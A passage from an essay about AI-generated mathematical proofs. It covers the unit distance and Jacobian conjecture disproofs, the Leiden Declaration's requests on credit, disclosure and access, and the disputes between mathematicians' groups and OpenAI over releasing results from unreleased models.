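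The mathematicians whose work the model used also deserve credit. Melanie Matchett Wood points out in the companion paper that the model's write-up doesn't properly reference closely related ideas in the literature. If a person had written it, readers would assume that the person had found the ideas independently, without knowing the earlier work, but they can't assume this of a model that is in some sense "familiar" with all the earlier work. As experts who already knew the literature, Alon and colleagues were able to make up for the omission by naming Ellenberg and Venkatesh, Golod and Shafarevich, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna in their abstract.

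Victor Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected, when they published their papers, that an AI might use them to derive headline results, with possible financial gains for its owner. He also asks whether all mathematicians who post their work for anyone to read for free mean to offer it to AI companies as well. One can reply that open publication has always let strangers build on a theorem, and make money from it, without asking. In return, they were expected to cite the source, which the model's write-up did not do adequately.

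### What the Leiden Declaration asks

On 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Six days later, in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) wrote that the unit distance result challenged the norms of checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone. Work on the declaration had begun before that result. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and sixteen researchers spent the next eight months writing it. One of them, Rodrigo Ochigame, told Gizmodo that they published it only after they all agreed on every point.

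The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and The Decoder reported more than 3,000 signatures during the summer. Gowers broadly supports it but had not signed. Most of its requests concern attribution, transparency and access, and the two disproofs meet different ones:

| What the declaration asks | Unit distance disproof | Jacobian disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, not AI systems, take the credit and the responsibility | The paper names only a company | Alpöge announced the map under his own name |
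| Authors disclose the tools they used | OpenAI published the prompt, the answer and a summary of the reasoning | Alpöge named the model but published no prompt |
| Authors actively look for earlier work to credit | The model's answer cites little; Alon and colleagues traced the sources | The announcement cites no earlier mathematics |
| Anyone can follow the argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Graduate number theory is enough | School algebra and a little calculus are enough |
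| Press releases and posts do not replace peer review | A company announcement, with the proof and a companion paper | A post on X |

The rule about human credit is hard to apply to the unit distance proof. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have had the central idea, so putting an employee's name on the proof would mislead readers. Alper and colleagues argue that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. That is a good reason to credit Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, but it doesn't settle who deserves credit for the step that they and everyone else had missed.

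Responsibility is easier to assign than credit. A model cannot answer a letter about a gap in its proof or withdraw a paper, so a person has to vouch for the argument. Alon and colleagues can do that for their version, although none of them discovered the original proof. Recording who found a result separately from who is responsible for it would be more accurate, and the companion paper comes close to doing this.

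Alper and colleagues also ask that material not be used as training data without its authors' consent, and that governments pay for public computing infrastructure as an alternative to companies' tools. They worry that tight university budgets push mathematicians into working with companies on unequal terms. Some mathematicians are already moving to companies. Jacob Tsimerman, who wrote the companion paper with eight others, announced in July that he was leaving academia for OpenAI, on the same day he received the Fields Medal.

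### Results from models that outsiders cannot use

According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's unit distance model was not available to the public, and neither was Astra when OpenAI announced on 1 August that Astra had made ten more mathematical advances. But people outside Anthropic could use Claude Fable 5, so SonOfLilit could at least try to reconstruct how it might have found the Jacobian map.

Critics object that unreleased models divide mathematicians into those with access and those without, and that companies use the results as advertising. Alper and colleagues say companies seek publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate the work. In September, after AI had solved another major problem, 25 Fields medallists declared a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion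 of their discipline*).

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) made the most specific request. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models and set out how they should release results if they carried on anyway. The group had asked mathematicians for their views after OpenAI announced, without giving details, that it had many results, and more than 600 replied. AGMAI stressed the norm that a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Authors also customarily give talks and answer their colleagues' questions.

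A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 files. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called this "a demonstration of power" and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its central request. AHM also reported, and rejected, OpenAI's position that the release advances mathematics.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mocked the complaint that nobody had asked for the results by imagining the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, who had sent him pages of unexpected identities. The comparison is a fair reply to that complaint, since mathematicians have never needed permission to solve a problem. It doesn't answer AGMAI's objection about access, because Ramanujan wasn't withholding a tool from other mathematicians.

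By late October AGMAI was objecting to OpenAI's delay in releasing some of its results. OpenAI had asked a group of scientists to lead work on them, and AGMAI wanted everyone to have the same access, according to a statement that theHigherGeometer quoted on 27 October. OpenAI replied that it had held the results back until the Lean formalisation was complete. AGMAI answered that, by OpenAI's own account, the formalisation was now complete, so there was no scientific reason to keep waiting. OpenAI was therefore criticised both for publishing and for holding back. The two complaints are compatible for anyone who, like AGMAI, would have preferred that the company not run the tests at all.

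OpenAI said in May that it ran such tests to learn whether its models could contribute to research. The unit distance result is a good example of such a contribution. Readers can check the proof without the model, and within weeks people had simplified it, improved it and applied its ideas to other problems. To find out how often the model fails and what a success costs, they would need access to it or much fuller records from OpenAI.

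Doing the same for hundreds of results is harder. Bessis says he once announced a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that someone younger would write it up, and later saw that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so. The Jacobian conjecture was famous enough for people to compete to explain the map that disproved it, but few of the problems in a release of 700 files are that famous. Aaronson, who counts 372 papers in the release, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood its new ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He considers this a further reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless one is happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well.
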